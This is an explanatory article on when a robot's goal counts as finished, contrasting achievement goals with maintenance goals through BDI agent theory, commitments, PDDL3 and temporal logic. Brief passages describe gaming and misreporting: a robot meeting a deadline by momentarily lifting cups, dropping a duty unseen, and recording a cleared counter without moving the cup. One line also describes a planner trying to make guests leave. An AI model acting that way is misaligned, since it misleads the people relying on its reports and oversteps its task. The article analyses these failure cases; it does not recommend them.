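# Achievement goals and maintenance goals: deciding when a robot's task is finished

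## Reaching a state once and keeping it

In robotics and the theory of software agents, a goal is a condition that a machine works to bring about or preserve. An *achievement goal* is to make a condition true once, and the robot drops the goal when it believes the condition is true. A *maintenance goal* is to keep a condition true over a period, and it stays in force even while the condition holds. For example, "Clear the counter" gives a kitchen robot an achievement goal, while "Keep the counter clear" gives it a maintenance goal. A task with a maintenance goal is an *ongoing duty*.

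Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, illustrates achievement and maintenance goals with a self-driving car, which drops its destination as a goal on arrival, and a thermostat, which keeps its temperature range as a goal after the room is warm enough. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls much the same two types "transient" and "invariant". The same battery can be involved in both, since charging it to 80% is one of Sifakis's transient goals and never letting it run flat would be an invariant one. In 2000, Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland argued in *Maintainability* that most agents have to do more than reach a goal state, but in 2008 van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff observed in *Goals in Agent Systems* that most research was still on achievement goals.

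### What a photograph settles

A *state* is the way the world is at one moment, such as where each cup is and whether the drawer is open. A *condition* is a statement that is true or false of a state, such as "nothing lies on the counter". A photograph of a bare kitchen counter at six in the evening records one state, which is enough to judge whether the goal "clear the counter" has been met. It isn't enough for "keep the counter clear", because greasy pans could have stood there from breakfast until five to six. In the classification by van Riemsdijk and colleagues, achievement goals concern a single state and maintenance goals concern many.

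Even for the one-off job, the camera has to catch everything that the condition covers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RobotWorld*, a set of 84 simulated robot tasks, accept a white mug as placed only if it touches the table and the gripper has let go of it. A counter can look bare because the robot is holding the last cup just outside the frame. But with a good enough picture the matter is closed. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), "Tidy the table" is a job of this sort: the waste goes into bins, a wallet or sunglasses case goes into a basket, and these conditions have to hold at the end. The table an hour later is nobody's concern. (There is a small duty tucked inside the job, since the robot has to preserve its earlier placements while it makes the remaining ones.)

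Other people cause most of the changes during that hour. Sifakis separates the actions that an agent chooses from those that originate in its surroundings. A change that the robot did not cause is an *exogenous event*, such as a person putting down a cup or taking one away. In a kitchen without exogenous events, the two instructions would be nearly equivalent, because a robot that cleared the counter and then left it alone would also have kept it clear. A robot standing beside an empty counter looks the same whether it has finished or is still keeping the counter clear, until someone puts down another cup and only the second robot responds.

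### Three readings of "keep the counter clear"

People who say "keep the counter clear" can mean at least three things.

On the *strict reading*, nothing may ever lie there. A single plate, even for a moment, violates the goal, and removing the plate afterwards does not undo the violation.

On the *deadline reading*, any number of objects may appear on the counter during the day, but each must be removed within a set time, say ten minutes.

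On the *set-hours reading*, the counter has to be clear only during certain hours, such as when someone cooks from 18:00 to 19:00. Clutter at 15:00 doesn't count as a failure.

*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) describes a close counterpart for each. PDDL is the standard language for stating problems to planning programs. In earlier versions, a plan's top-level goals applied only to its final state. Gerevini and Long added constraints on the whole sequence of states: `always` for a condition that must hold in every state, `always-within` for a response with a time limit, and `hold-during` for a condition that must hold between two stated times.

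Stating the readings this exactly reveals two problems. The operator `always` includes the state in which the plan begins, so a robot that receives the instruction while the breakfast things are still out has failed the strict reading before it moves. Gerevini and Long's first version of the language also has no degrees of violation, so a spoon left there for a second counts the same as a roasting tin left there for a week.

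A robot can satisfy the deadline reading without keeping the counter clear. According to *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017), `always-within` means that whenever one condition occurs, another must hold within a given time. If this is taken literally, a robot could lift each cup for a second every nine minutes, put it back, and never break a ten-minute limit. It also matters whether the limit applies to each object or to the whole counter. If a new cup arrives every five minutes and the robot removes each one eight minutes later, every cup meets the deadline but the counter is never clear.

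How much the tests' results differ depends on the household. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a framework for robots that act unasked, includes a timed log of people's belongings moving around a home. A chessboard, a deck of cards and some tea appear on the table at 18:00, and a cup at 18:10. The tea and the cup go back to the cupboard at 18:50, and the games go back to the bookshelf at 19:00. Suppose those four things were on the kitchen counter instead, nothing else was there all evening, and the robot given the duty never moved.

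| Reading | The idle robot's result |
|---|---|
| Strict | Fails at 18:00 |
| Deadline of 90 minutes | Passes; the longest stay is 60 minutes |
| Deadline of 30 minutes | Fails four times, once for each object |
| Set hours, 18:30 to 19:30 | Fails |
| Set hours, 19:30 to 21:00 | Passes |

An idle robot can pass a test of an ongoing duty if the required state would have held anyway, so we learn little about the robot from a pass until we know what would have happened without it. This is less of a concern with "clear the counter", because the cups would seldom be gone within the few minutes the job takes unless the robot moved them.

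An average can also hide a missed deadline. In *Exploratory Retrieval-Augmented Planning For Continual Embodied Instruction Following*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2025) gave simulated household robots standing instructions such as "If the temperature is high, open the window", which they contrast with one-time directives. They measured the share of triggered tasks that the robot completed and the mean number of steps it needed after the trigger. These measures are close to the deadline reading, but they don't show whether each task was finished within a set limit. In their worked example, three instructions take 7, 4 and 10 steps. The mean is 7, but the third instruction would miss a limit of eight steps.

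Whichever reading applies, somebody has to specify when the duty begins and ends. Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk, in *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*, list several patterns: a condition may have to hold always, until some event, from a trigger onwards, between two triggers, or during repeated periods. They also describe an "achieve then maintain" goal, with the example of an assistant program that books a meeting and then keeps it in the participants' diaries. A robot that has to keep a dirty counter clear has the same kind of goal. It must first clear the counter, and removing the last cup looks exactly like the end of a one-off job. But the duty continues until, say, the guests have gone home or somebody cancels it, regardless of whether the counter is clear.

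### Tasks that resemble a duty

"Wipe the counter every evening" is a series of achievements. After each wiping, the robot may switch itself off until the next day, and the state of the counter at noon doesn't matter. The set-hours reading is the closest to this one, but the two differ if someone puts down a cup at 18:20. A robot on duty from 18:00 to 19:00 has to deal with the cup, while a robot that only had to wipe the counter, and did so at 18:00, is finished for the day. On the strictest version of the set-hours reading, the robot on duty has already failed once the cup is there.

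"Stir the pot" describes a process. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call this kind of goal a *perform goal*, a goal to execute actions rather than a goal about how the world should be. Whether the robot has met it depends only on whether it stirred, even if the sauce is burnt. If the cook actually wants the sauce not to burn, the goal is a maintenance goal and stirring is only a means to it, so turning down the heat might work better.

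An achievement goal with a required rest period, such as building a stack of blocks that stands for three seconds, is the hardest kind to tell apart from a maintenance goal. The condition has to stay true for a while, but the task still ends. Yang and colleagues have a flying robot that must hold a hanging load steady for at least the final two seconds. If the load swings out of bounds, the count restarts from zero. They distinguish this *hold condition* from a *fixed-window condition*, where one violation inside a stated interval is final. If the stack collapses after 2.9 seconds, the robot loses some time but may rebuild it. Once the stack has stood for three seconds, the task is finished, even if something knocks the stack down five minutes later. The rest period is there to rule out a stack that stands only for a lucky instant, not because anyone particularly needs the blocks to be standing.

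Requiring a state to last for some time does not by itself make a task a maintenance goal. A robot asked to build a stack that stands for an hour can still be allowed to start over each time the stack falls. But if someone wants the counter clear from 18:00 to 19:00, the robot cannot make up for a failure during that hour by clearing the counter later.

### Policies, episodes and success checks

Many current robots run on a learned *policy*, a rule that turns what the robot observes into its next actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a policy that follows spoken or written instructions as

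π(A_t | o_t), with o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t].

The observation o_t consists of camera images I_t, the instruction ℓ_t and the robot's joint readings q_t, and A_t is a short sequence of future actions. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy of this kind that engineers make by further training a model, first trained on images and text from the web, to produce motor commands.

The formula has no term for elapsed time or for a goal that the robot has already dropped. According to Kadam and Parsa, most VLAs work only from the present moment, although a few keep some memory of earlier images. A VLA without memory cannot distinguish a cup that arrives after the job is over from one that it has not yet removed. Such a policy suits a robot that should remove whatever it sees, but it needs another program to supply the missing information for the deadline reading, which depends on how long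 a cup has stood there, or the set-hours reading, which needs a clock. It also cannot tell that a one-off job is finished and that it should leave later cups alone, so a timer, a person or a supervising program has to stop it.

In most experiments the robot stops when the *episode* ends, an episode being a single trial that runs from a prepared starting state to a cut-off. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) contrasts episodic tasks, in which the surroundings return to an initial state after every trial, with continuing tasks, in which the interaction goes on and all of its rewards count. Wan and colleagues trained four learning algorithms on five simulated bodies without any resets, then added resets at rare random moments, and on the whole the algorithms learned significantly better behaviour with them. One reason is that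 a reset lifts a robot out of a bad situation it has not learned to escape, which no one does for a robot in a kitchen.

Calling a long run "one episode" does no harm. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) treats the divisions in a record as irrelevant if they neither reset the interaction nor give the learner information. A problem arises when a robot experiences only short trials that end soon after the counter is clear, because it never encounters a cup that arrives later.

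A *success check* is the program that determines whether an episode counts as a success. In a simulator, it can read positions and contacts directly, including ones the robot can't observe. Yang and colleagues' checks use the recorded states and events and ignore an agent's own announcement that it has finished. For an ongoing duty, such a check can show only whether the robot fulfilled it during the episode.

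### The two errors

A robot that mistakes a maintenance goal for an achievement goal may drop it as soon as its condition is first met. Suppose the robot clears the counter at 8:10, correctly sees that the counter is clear, reports that it has finished and returns to its charging dock. If someone leaves a cup there at 8:30, the cup is still there at noon. The usual remedy in agent theory is to let the goal return when its condition fails. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) distinguishes reactive maintenance goals, which "re-appear" whenever the condition fails and call for repair, from proactive ones, which call for preventing the failure.

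This error is easy to confuse with misperception. Some of the general-purpose models that Yang and colleagues put in control of robots stopped correcting an unfinished task because they wrongly assessed the goal as already met, and better perception might have prevented this. The robot that docks at 8:10 assesses the counter correctly but misinterprets its task.

The reverse error is to carry on with a task that is already complete. A robot told once, in the morning, to clear the counter may still be clearing it at six that evening, and take away the chopping board that the cook has just put down. A robot can also spoil its own result by continuing to move. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*, changed the instructions of simulated robot arms mid-task and let the VLAs controlling them run for 300 more actions, without stopping them if they reached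 the new goal. When the change concerned the final state of the scene, one VLA, DM0.5, kept the new goal true for ten observations in a row in 64.9% of trials, but the goal was true at the end in only 0.22%. An arm would leave a drawer open for a moment, as the new instruction required, and then close it.

Jiang and colleagues also restarted pairs of arms from identical situations, one with the old instruction and one with the new. In 40 of the 94 pairs, the arm with the new instruction met the new goal for ten observations. In 37 of those 40, the arm with the old instruction did too. Many of the arms had probably never taken up the new task and had only passed through its goal while finishing the old one, so this is not a clear case of overshooting.

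## How agent theory keeps a goal in force and when it lets go

The robot that docks at 8:10 and ignores the cup at 8:30 has dropped its goal too early. Researchers who study software agents, which are programs that choose their own actions, have written rules for when an agent should keep or drop a goal. Most of these rules are for *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents.

A BDI agent stores beliefs, desires and intentions as ordinary data. Beliefs are statements that it treats as true. A robot "believes" that the counter is clear if that statement is in its store or follows from what is there. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, point out that BDI agents have beliefs rather than knowledge, because the stored statements can be wrong. Desires are goals the agent would like to reach, and intentions are the goals it has adopted,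 together with plans for reaching them.

The plans usually come from a library written by a programmer. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* writes an entry as φ[α]ψ, which means that α is a reasonable plan for achieving ψ when the agent believes φ. A kitchen robot might have an entry for carrying a cup to the dishwasher (α) in order to clear the counter (ψ) when it believes a cup is on it (φ). The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, chooses plans that suit its goals and beliefs, and carries out a step.

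Finishing a plan does not complete the goal. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) gives rules under which an agent with an achievement goal checks its success condition during the plan and again afterwards. If a robot clearing a cup from a counter has carried out every step but still believes the cup is there, it has to find another plan. If a person takes the cup away halfway through, the robot can stop early.

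### Three reasons for dropping a goal

Cohen and Levesque built their theory of intention on the *persistent goal* in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). An agent stays committed to such a goal until it achieves the goal, knows the goal is impossible, or no longer has a reason for it. For example, a robot clearing the counter so that the cook can roll out dough may stop when the counter is clear, when it finds that the remaining pan is bolted down, or when the cook decides to order a pizza instead.

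This works well for "clear the counter" but produces the 8:10 error when applied to "keep the counter clear". A related rule prevents the robot from adopting the second goal if the counter is already bare. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) lists properties that researchers have wanted goals to have, and one of them is that a goal should not already hold.

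One possible repair is to include the whole period in the goal. "The counter is clear at every moment until ten tonight" cannot come true before ten, so the robot can't stop at the first success, as the first wording allowed. But this is the strict reading again, so if a cup appears on the counter at 8:30, the robot correctly concludes that the goal is impossible and may drop it.

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Maintenance commitments*, similarly object to writing a promise of upkeep as "always in the future p". In their example, a gardener promises to keep a lawn green, the lawn loses its colour, and the gardener restores it. Under the "always" wording, the gardener broke the promise as soon as the lawn lost its colour, even though restoring it is a large part of what the owner is paying for.

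An agent therefore has to keep a maintenance goal both while its condition holds and when the condition temporarily fails. Of Cohen and Levesque's three reasons for dropping a goal, irrelevance still applies, and so does impossibility if it means that the agent can no longer restore the condition.

### The life cycle of a duty

Harland and colleagues (2013) write a maintenance goal as

maintain(κ, C, R, P, S, F).

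Here κ is the context in which the goal applies and C is the condition to keep true. R is a recovery goal for when C has failed, and P is a preventive goal for when C is about to fail. S and F are the success and failure conditions. An achievement goal has only κ, S and F.

The important change is that C and S are now separate. For the kitchen robot, C could be "the counter is clear" and S "it is past 22:00". The word "success" is a little misleading. Harland and colleagues (2022) explain that S marks when the goal stops being relevant, which doesn't mean the agent has accomplished anything.

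The goal begins in a state called Pending, where the agent has it on its list but does not check C. When the agent activates an achievement goal, the goal becomes Active and the agent looks for a plan. When it activates a maintenance goal, the goal moves to Monitoring instead, where the agent checks C against its beliefs but carries out no plan for the goal.

If the agent comes to believe that C is false, the maintenance goal becomes Active and the agent adopts R. The agent doesn't deliberate about this step, since the rules trigger it from the condition alone. R is an ordinary achievement goal with a life cycle of its own, and the agent drops it on success. The maintenance goal then returns to Monitoring. A day in the kitchen could look like this:

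| Time | Event | Duty: keep the counter clear | Recovery goal: clear the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The duty starts with breakfast things out | Monitoring, then Active | Active |
| 8:10 | The robot removes the last plate | Monitoring | None |
| 8:30 | Someone leaves a cup | Active | Active |
| 8:32 | The robot removes the cup | Monitoring | None |
| 22:00 | The success condition comes true | None | None |

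At 8:10 and 8:32 the robot really has finished something, and it can say so. What it has finished is the recovery goal.

The agent can also put a duty into a Suspended state, which would suit the cook who needs a chopping board on the counter at six. In Harland and colleagues' 2022 account, the agent then stops monitoring the condition and aborts any recovery under way, so cups may pile up without any response. When the agent resumes the duty, it can go back to Monitoring or straight to the recovery.

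An agent can drop a goal, discarding it and its plans at once, or abort it, which means carrying out clean-up actions first, such as telling mission control that a Mars rover is giving up an experiment. A kitchen robot that aborts a recovery could put down the glass in its gripper. But in the 2013 rules, an abort from Monitoring involves no clean-up, because no plan is running. A robot could therefore give up its duty without telling anyone while the counter is clear, when the people in the kitchen can't see that it has stopped.

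Under the same rules, the agent drops the whole maintenance goal if the recovery goal R fails or if the agent drops or aborts R. It also drops any achievement goal for which it can find no plan. One cup out of reach at 8:30 could therefore end the duty for the day, and the robot would then ignore a cup within easy reach at 9:00. In the 2022 version, the agent tries again, and it may mark the duty as failed if it believes it cannot restore the condition. Retrying suits a household better, but it needs a limit, or the robot may spend the afternoon trying to pick up a cup it cannot move.

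### Recharging after the fact or in advance

*Reactive maintenance* uses the recovery goal R, and *proactive maintenance* uses the preventive goal P. Simon Duff, James Harland and John Thangarajah described both forms for BDI agents in 2006. The agent adopts P based on a prediction, while C is still true.

Suppose a cleaning robot has to keep its battery above 20%. The battery is at 45% when someone asks the robot to clean the upstairs bathroom, and the trip there and back will use 30 percentage points.

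The reactive version accepts, because 45% is above 20%. Once the robot has used 25 points, the battery is at 20% and the condition is false. The robot then adopts the goal of recharging, but getting to the dock takes another 5 points, so it arrives at 15%. The condition stays false until the charger brings the battery back above 20%.

The proactive version calculates 45 − 30 = 15 and postpones the trip until it has charged to more than 50%.

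A prediction can be too low or too high. If the trip takes 35 points, a robot that sets off at 52% returns with 17%. If the trip takes only 20, the robot that refused at 45% would have returned with 25%. Harland and colleagues (2022) note that lookahead is generally not fully reliable and reaches only a limited way into the future.

The recovery target can be higher than the threshold. In one of the 2013 examples, a Mars rover must keep at least 10% charge, its recovery goal is 30%, and its preventive goal is 60%. If the recovery target were also 10%, the rover could drop below the threshold again after a few metres. *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2010) describes a proactive case, in which a rescue robot called Alpha has 30 minutes of battery left and needs at least 15 to reach its search area. If the return trip takes as long, it has no time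 to search, so it recharges first.

Batteries are a convenient example because the robot's own actions use most of the charge, so it can go through its plans and add up how much they will use. Checking its plans would also stop a kitchen robot from putting a tray on the counter, but it would need some way of predicting people to know that a guest is about to put down a glass. Without one, it can only react, and some lapses are unavoidable.

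### When errands threaten a duty

A robot with a duty usually has other work too. If an errand would violate the duty, Harland and colleagues (2022) consider it rational to suspend or abort the errand rather than knowingly let the condition fail. They also point out that several errands together may break a condition even when a smaller selection would not. Suppose the cleaning robot is at 60% charge and could make two trips, one that uses 30 points and one that uses 15. Making both would leave it at 15%.

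Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, tested ways of choosing the next action when an agent has both achievement and maintenance goals. They simulated a rover on a 20 by 20 grid with a charging depot in the centre. The battery held 40 units, each move used one, and the rover had to visit up to 15 randomly chosen cells.

The reactive versions had to keep more than 20 units of charge. No cell is more than about 20 moves from the centre, so a rover that has just reached the threshold can still get home from anywhere. The proactive versions only had to keep more charge than they needed to return from their current position. The threshold of 20 was therefore a safety margin, and dipping below it did no harm as long as the rover reached the depot. Similarly, whether the cleaning robot's 15% charge matters depends on why the threshold was set at 20%. It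 may be there to leave enough charge for getting home or to protect the battery.

Wu and colleagues compared their scheduler with an older method by Duff and colleagues. In the reactive form of the older method, the rover heads for the depot as soon as it violates the condition. The new scheduler simulates many possible continuations before each action, so the rover can fit recharging in among its other errands and use one move for several of them. Every version visited all its cells. The older reactive method used the most battery, and proactive versions used less than reactive ones. The new scheduler used less than the older method in both forms, and its advantage was clear when there were many cells to visit. Wu and colleagues did not report how often or for how long the reactive rovers were below their threshold.

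The scheduler does nothing if the agent has no errands and all its conditions hold, since waiting is then the best way to preserve the current state. This makes sense for a rover that loses charge only by moving, but a kitchen robot also has to notice what people do while it waits.

### Duties with a beginning and an end

"Once the counter is clear, keep it clear until the guests have gone" is an "achieve then maintain" instruction. Dastani and colleagues showed how an agent could carry out such instructions using only the two basic goal types, so programmers could add them to existing agent languages.

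Their agent keeps one list of full instructions, written in temporal logic, and another of basic goals, which take the form A(φ) for "achieve φ" or M(φ, τ) for "maintain φ until τ". If the counter is dirty at the start, the agent suspends the full instruction and adds A(counter clear) to the second list. When the last plate is gone, it reactivates the instruction and replaces it with M(counter clear, guests gone). Clearing the counter at 8:10 now starts the next phase, so the robot has no reason to go back to its dock.

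An instruction can also apply repeatedly, as in "whenever guests arrive, keep the counter clear until they leave". The agent then adds a new maintenance goal at each arrival and keeps the instruction for the next one. The general rules for such instructions start the maintenance goal only if the condition already holds when the trigger occurs. If the counter is cluttered when guests arrive, the programmer must add another rule or goal to get it cleared.

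A larger restriction is that Dastani and colleagues assume φ stays true until τ once the agent has adopted M(φ, τ), so they include no step for restoring it. The assumption fits one of their examples, an assistant program that must not book travel before someone approves the budget, because the program only has to refrain from booking. It doesn't fit a counter that guests can reach, where the robot would still need the recovery loop of Harland and colleagues.

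### Two meanings of "80% complete"

An owner may ask a robot how far it has got. For an achievement goal, the robot could answer that four of five cups are gone. For a maintenance goal, the question is ambiguous, and Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith (2015) answer it with two separate percentages in *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*.

*Recovery completeness* measures how far the agent has restored the condition after a violation. *Permanent completeness* measures how close the goal is to being irrelevant. In one example, a Mars rover has to keep its battery at 30% or more until it has explored a rock and a canyon. At the start, the goal is 0% permanently complete. While the rover is exploring the rock, its charge falls below 30%, and recovery completeness is 0%. Recharging brings recovery completeness to 100%, but the rover must still keep its battery at 30% or more. When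 it has finished exploring the rock, one of the two parts of the success condition is true, so the goal is 50% permanently complete.

The rover then finds four targets in the canyon. The success condition now has five parts, of which one is true, so permanent completeness drops from 50% to 20%. The new estimate is better because it accounts for the extra work ahead, during which the rover will need its battery. A user may still find it odd that the figure can go down.

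The 8:10 error is to confuse these two numbers. When the last plate has gone, recovery completeness is 100%, but permanent completeness may still be close to zero. For a duty with no success condition, such as the 2013 rover's battery duty, permanent completeness would stay at zero. Neither number measures how well the robot has done its duty, since a rover could spend half its mission below 30% charge and still reach 100% on both.

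### Who may end a duty

In Harland and colleagues' goal life cycle, an agent can drop a goal whenever it decides to, but it may not be entitled to do so if someone is relying on it. Telang and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's goals, which are private, from its *commitments*, which it owes to another agent.

In a *maintenance commitment*, a debtor promises a creditor that once a starting condition holds, the debtor will keep another condition true until a discharge condition holds. A failure condition marks the point at which a lapse becomes a breach. In the gardening example, the duty starts when the parties agree on a contract and ends when the contract runs out, and the failure condition is a dead lawn.

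A temporary lapse does not break the commitment. Telang and colleagues illustrate this with a manufacturer that promises an airline to keep an aircraft engine running. When the engine stops, the commitment moves to a state called Sustain, and the manufacturer adopts an achievement goal to repair it. Once the engine runs again, the commitment returns to its normal state. It can end in several ways, shown here for a robot that has promised to keep the counter clear while guests are in the house:

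| Event | Final status |
|---|---|
| The host calls off the party, so the guests will never arrive | Expired |
| The guests leave | Satisfied |
| The host releases the robot from its promise | Terminated |
| The robot cancels before the guests arrive | Terminated |
| The robot cancels while the guests are there | Violated |
| The failure condition comes true during a lapse | Violated |

Only the creditor can release the debtor, so once the duty has begun, a robot breaks its promise if it decides for itself that the counter has been clear for long enough.

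One person's release may not end the robot's goal. Under the rules of Telang and colleagues, an agent terminates a maintenance goal when the commitment behind it has expired or terminated, provided the goal supports no other commitment. If the host and the caterer have both asked for a clear counter, the robot keeps the counter clear even after the host has released the robot.

A commitment counts as "Satisfied" even if the discharge condition comes true during a lapse, as long as the failure condition never came true. If the guests leave while the counter is still covered in glasses, as it has been all evening, the robot has still satisfied its commitment. Anyone who wants a ten-minute limit has to write it into the failure condition, for example as "an object has been on the counter for more than ten minutes".

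When a task becomes impossible, the goal can end and the commitment can be violated at the same time. If the engine is beyond repair, the manufacturer's goal fails and it has no reason to keep trying, but it has also broken its promise and, in the example, owes the airline a penalty. Telang and colleagues' life cycle has no separate ending for a debtor who could not have prevented the failure. The parties can narrow the failure condition, as in one of Telang and colleagues' lawn examples, where the gardener is in breach only if the lawn dies in normal weather. If it died in a drought, the gardener would still owe the owner a green lawn until the end of the year, or until the owner agreed to a release.

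Handing over a duty takes more than one step because the life cycle has no transition that replaces one debtor with another. An agent can get a second agent to promise to keep the condition true, but the first agent still has its commitments to others. To complete a handover between two kitchen robots, the second would have to make its own commitment to the host, and the host would then have to release the first. If the host releases the first robot before the second commits, neither is responsible for the counter in between.

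### When the beliefs are wrong

All these rules depend on what the agent believes. If a cup is behind the kettle but the robot believes the counter is clear, the duty remains in Monitoring and the robot leaves the cup there.

Harland and colleagues (2013) specify that the agent carries out no plans in the monitoring state, so it cannot go and look, and something else has to keep its beliefs up to date. A fixed camera above the counter might do this. A mobile robot would need a further goal of inspecting the counter, just as the gardener in Telang and colleagues' paper adopts the goal of inspecting the lawn every week. The time between inspections limits how soon the robot can guarantee to act. If it looks at the counter every 15 minutes, it cannot guarantee to remove each cup within ten.

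A successful recovery does not prove that the condition holds. In the 2013 rules, an action succeeds if the agent believes that the action's precondition is true, and the agent updates its beliefs accordingly. Harland and colleagues chose this simplification and left sensing actions for other work. A robot that followed the rule could close its gripper beside the cup, make the movements for carrying it away, and record that the counter was clear.

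The debtor and creditor can also disagree about the state of a commitment. Telang and colleagues assume that they agree and that all agents have sufficiently accurate sensors, so the theory has no procedure for settling a disagreement. In a kitchen, the host may see a glass that the robot has missed. The host then believes that the commitment is in its Sustain state, while the robot believes that nothing is wrong.

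While the duty is in force, the robot can recover from a mistake about whether the counter is clear. It may overlook the cup at 8:30, then see it from another angle at 8:45 and remove it. A mistake about whether the duty has ended is worse. If the robot hears the front door, wrongly concludes that the guests have left and drops its goal, nothing in the life cycle restores the goal when it sees them in the hall. A robot should therefore require stronger evidence that a duty is over than that the counter is clear. It can't do this with an achievement goal, because it considers the task finished as soon as it believes the counter is clear.

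## What a finite observation can establish

Better sensors would prevent some mistakes about whether a task is over, but not all of them. "Keep the counter clear" may apply to the whole future, which a robot cannot observe. Even if the robot sees the counter perfectly, watching it for an hour may or may not settle whether the task is over, depending on what the instruction requires.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a notation for writing such requirements down. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, and roboticists now use it to describe missions. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of states. Here each state is the kitchen at one minute, and c stands for "the counter is clear". Four formulas will do for a start:

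- F c ("finally"): the counter is clear now or at some later minute.
- G c ("globally"): the counter is clear now and at every later minute.
- GF c: whichever minute we pick, the counter is clear then or at some later minute. People may clutter it any number of times, but it becomes clear again and again, without end.
- FG c: from some minute on, the counter is clear for good.

Many papers write ◇ for F and □ for G. F c is the achievement goal "clear the counter", and G c is the strict version of "keep the counter clear", which a single plate violates. GF c and FG c are more lenient versions. If someone leaves a cup on the counter every morning and the robot removes it every morning, GF c is true and FG c is false. FG c would suit a robot that may need a week to learn the kitchen's layout but must always keep the counter clear after that.

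### True, false and inconclusive

In *runtime verification*, a program called a monitor checks a running system against a formula. The monitor has seen only the first part of an infinite sequence, so *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) gives it three possible verdicts. The verdict is *true* if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, *false* if no continuation does, and *inconclusive* otherwise.

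In one example, a counter is clear at 18:00. Someone puts down a cup at 18:20, the counter is clear again at 18:26, and nothing else happens before 19:00.

| Formula | Can an hour prove it? | Can an hour refute it? | Verdict on this timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| F c | Yes | No | True from 18:00 |
| G c | No | Yes | False from 18:20 |
| GF c | No | No | Inconclusive throughout |
| FG c | No | No | Inconclusive throughout |

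One clear minute proves F c (the counter is clear at some point), whatever happens later. An hour of clutter would not refute it, because the robot could still clear the counter at 19:01. A finite observation can refute G c (the counter is always clear) but cannot prove it. The cup at 18:20 refutes it permanently. Without the cup, the verdict at 19:00 would have been inconclusive, and it would remain so even if the counter stayed clear for a year.

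No finite observation can settle whether GF c or FG c is true. After any observation, the counter could stay clear for ever, which would make both formulas true, or stay cluttered for ever, which would make both false. Bauer and colleagues call an observation "ugly" if nothing that follows could ever produce a definite verdict, and they point out that monitoring can then stop. For these two formulas, this is already the case before the first minute, so the owner doesn't need to run the monitor at all.

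The monitor for G c can never output "true", so no success detector can correctly report that a robot has completed such an open-ended duty. A detector that reports completion must be checking something else, such as F c or whether the counter is clear right now. This happened at 8:10, when the robot cleared away breakfast and went back to its dock.

*Model checking* can still prove G c, although observation cannot, because it examines every execution that a model of the system allows. For example, if the kitchen in the model is locked and has nobody in it, a clear counter stays clear forever in every execution. The proof is reliable only as far as the model matches the real kitchen.

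### Why "until" is different

An older distinction explains part of this pattern. A *safety property* rules out some "bad thing", and a *liveness property* requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas exact. Let σ be an infinite sequence of states, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite sequence and β any infinite continuation. With ⊨ for "satisfies", their definitions are:

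Safety: if σ ⊭ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ⊭ P for every β.

Liveness: for every α there is a β such that αβ ⊨ P.

A violation of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can undo it. G c is a safety property, and on the timeline it is violated at 18:20. The other three formulas are liveness properties, because however badly the hour goes, later events can still satisfy them.

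This distinction isn't quite enough for a robot that has to decide when to stop, because F c and GF c are both liveness properties, but an observer can confirm only F c. Bauer and colleagues call a property *co-safety* if, whenever it is true, some finite observation proves it, so F c is a co-safety property and GF c is not.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Keep the counter clear until the guests have gone" is written in LTL as c U g, where g means "the guests have gone" and U means "until". The safety part is that nothing lies on the counter before the guests go. The liveness part is that the guests eventually go, which should not be the robot's responsibility. A planning program that took the formula literally might try to make them leave.

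The *weak until*, c W g, removes this demand. It is true if c U g is true or if the guests never leave and the counter stays clear for ever. With either operator, the monitor can reach a definite verdict. If the guests leave at 18:15, the verdict becomes true then, and the cup at 18:20 doesn't change it. If they leave at 18:30, the verdict is already false, because of the cup at 18:20. A monitor can therefore confirm that a duty lasting until an observable event has been fulfilled, even though it cannot confirm G c.

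### Adding a time limit or the end of a shift

A time limit can also end the duty, as the guests' departure does. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes timed logics, which attach an interval to each operator. For example, G[0,60] c requires the counter to be clear at every minute from now until an hour from now. On the timeline, this formula is known to be false from 18:20, but the shorter duty G[0,15] c is known to be true from 18:15, so a success detector can report success and the robot can stop. An owner who wants the counter clear at 18:16 will have to give the robot another instruction.

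Sometimes we know that the shift will end but not when. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi study LTL formulas over finite sequences of states. Over such a sequence, G c means that the counter is clear until the end of the shift, which an observer can confirm when the shift is over.

The two lenient formulas, GF c and FG c, change more. On a finite sequence, GF c requires a clear minute at or after every minute, and for the last minute this can only be the last minute itself. FG c requires an unbroken clear stretch up to the end, which could be the last minute alone. Both formulas are therefore true exactly when the counter is clear at the last minute. They are true for the shift from 18:00 to 19:00, but they would have been false if the shift had ended at 18:22, although the counter had been clear for 20 of the 23 recorded minutes. A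 robot that left the counter cluttered all evening and cleared it just before the end would satisfy both.

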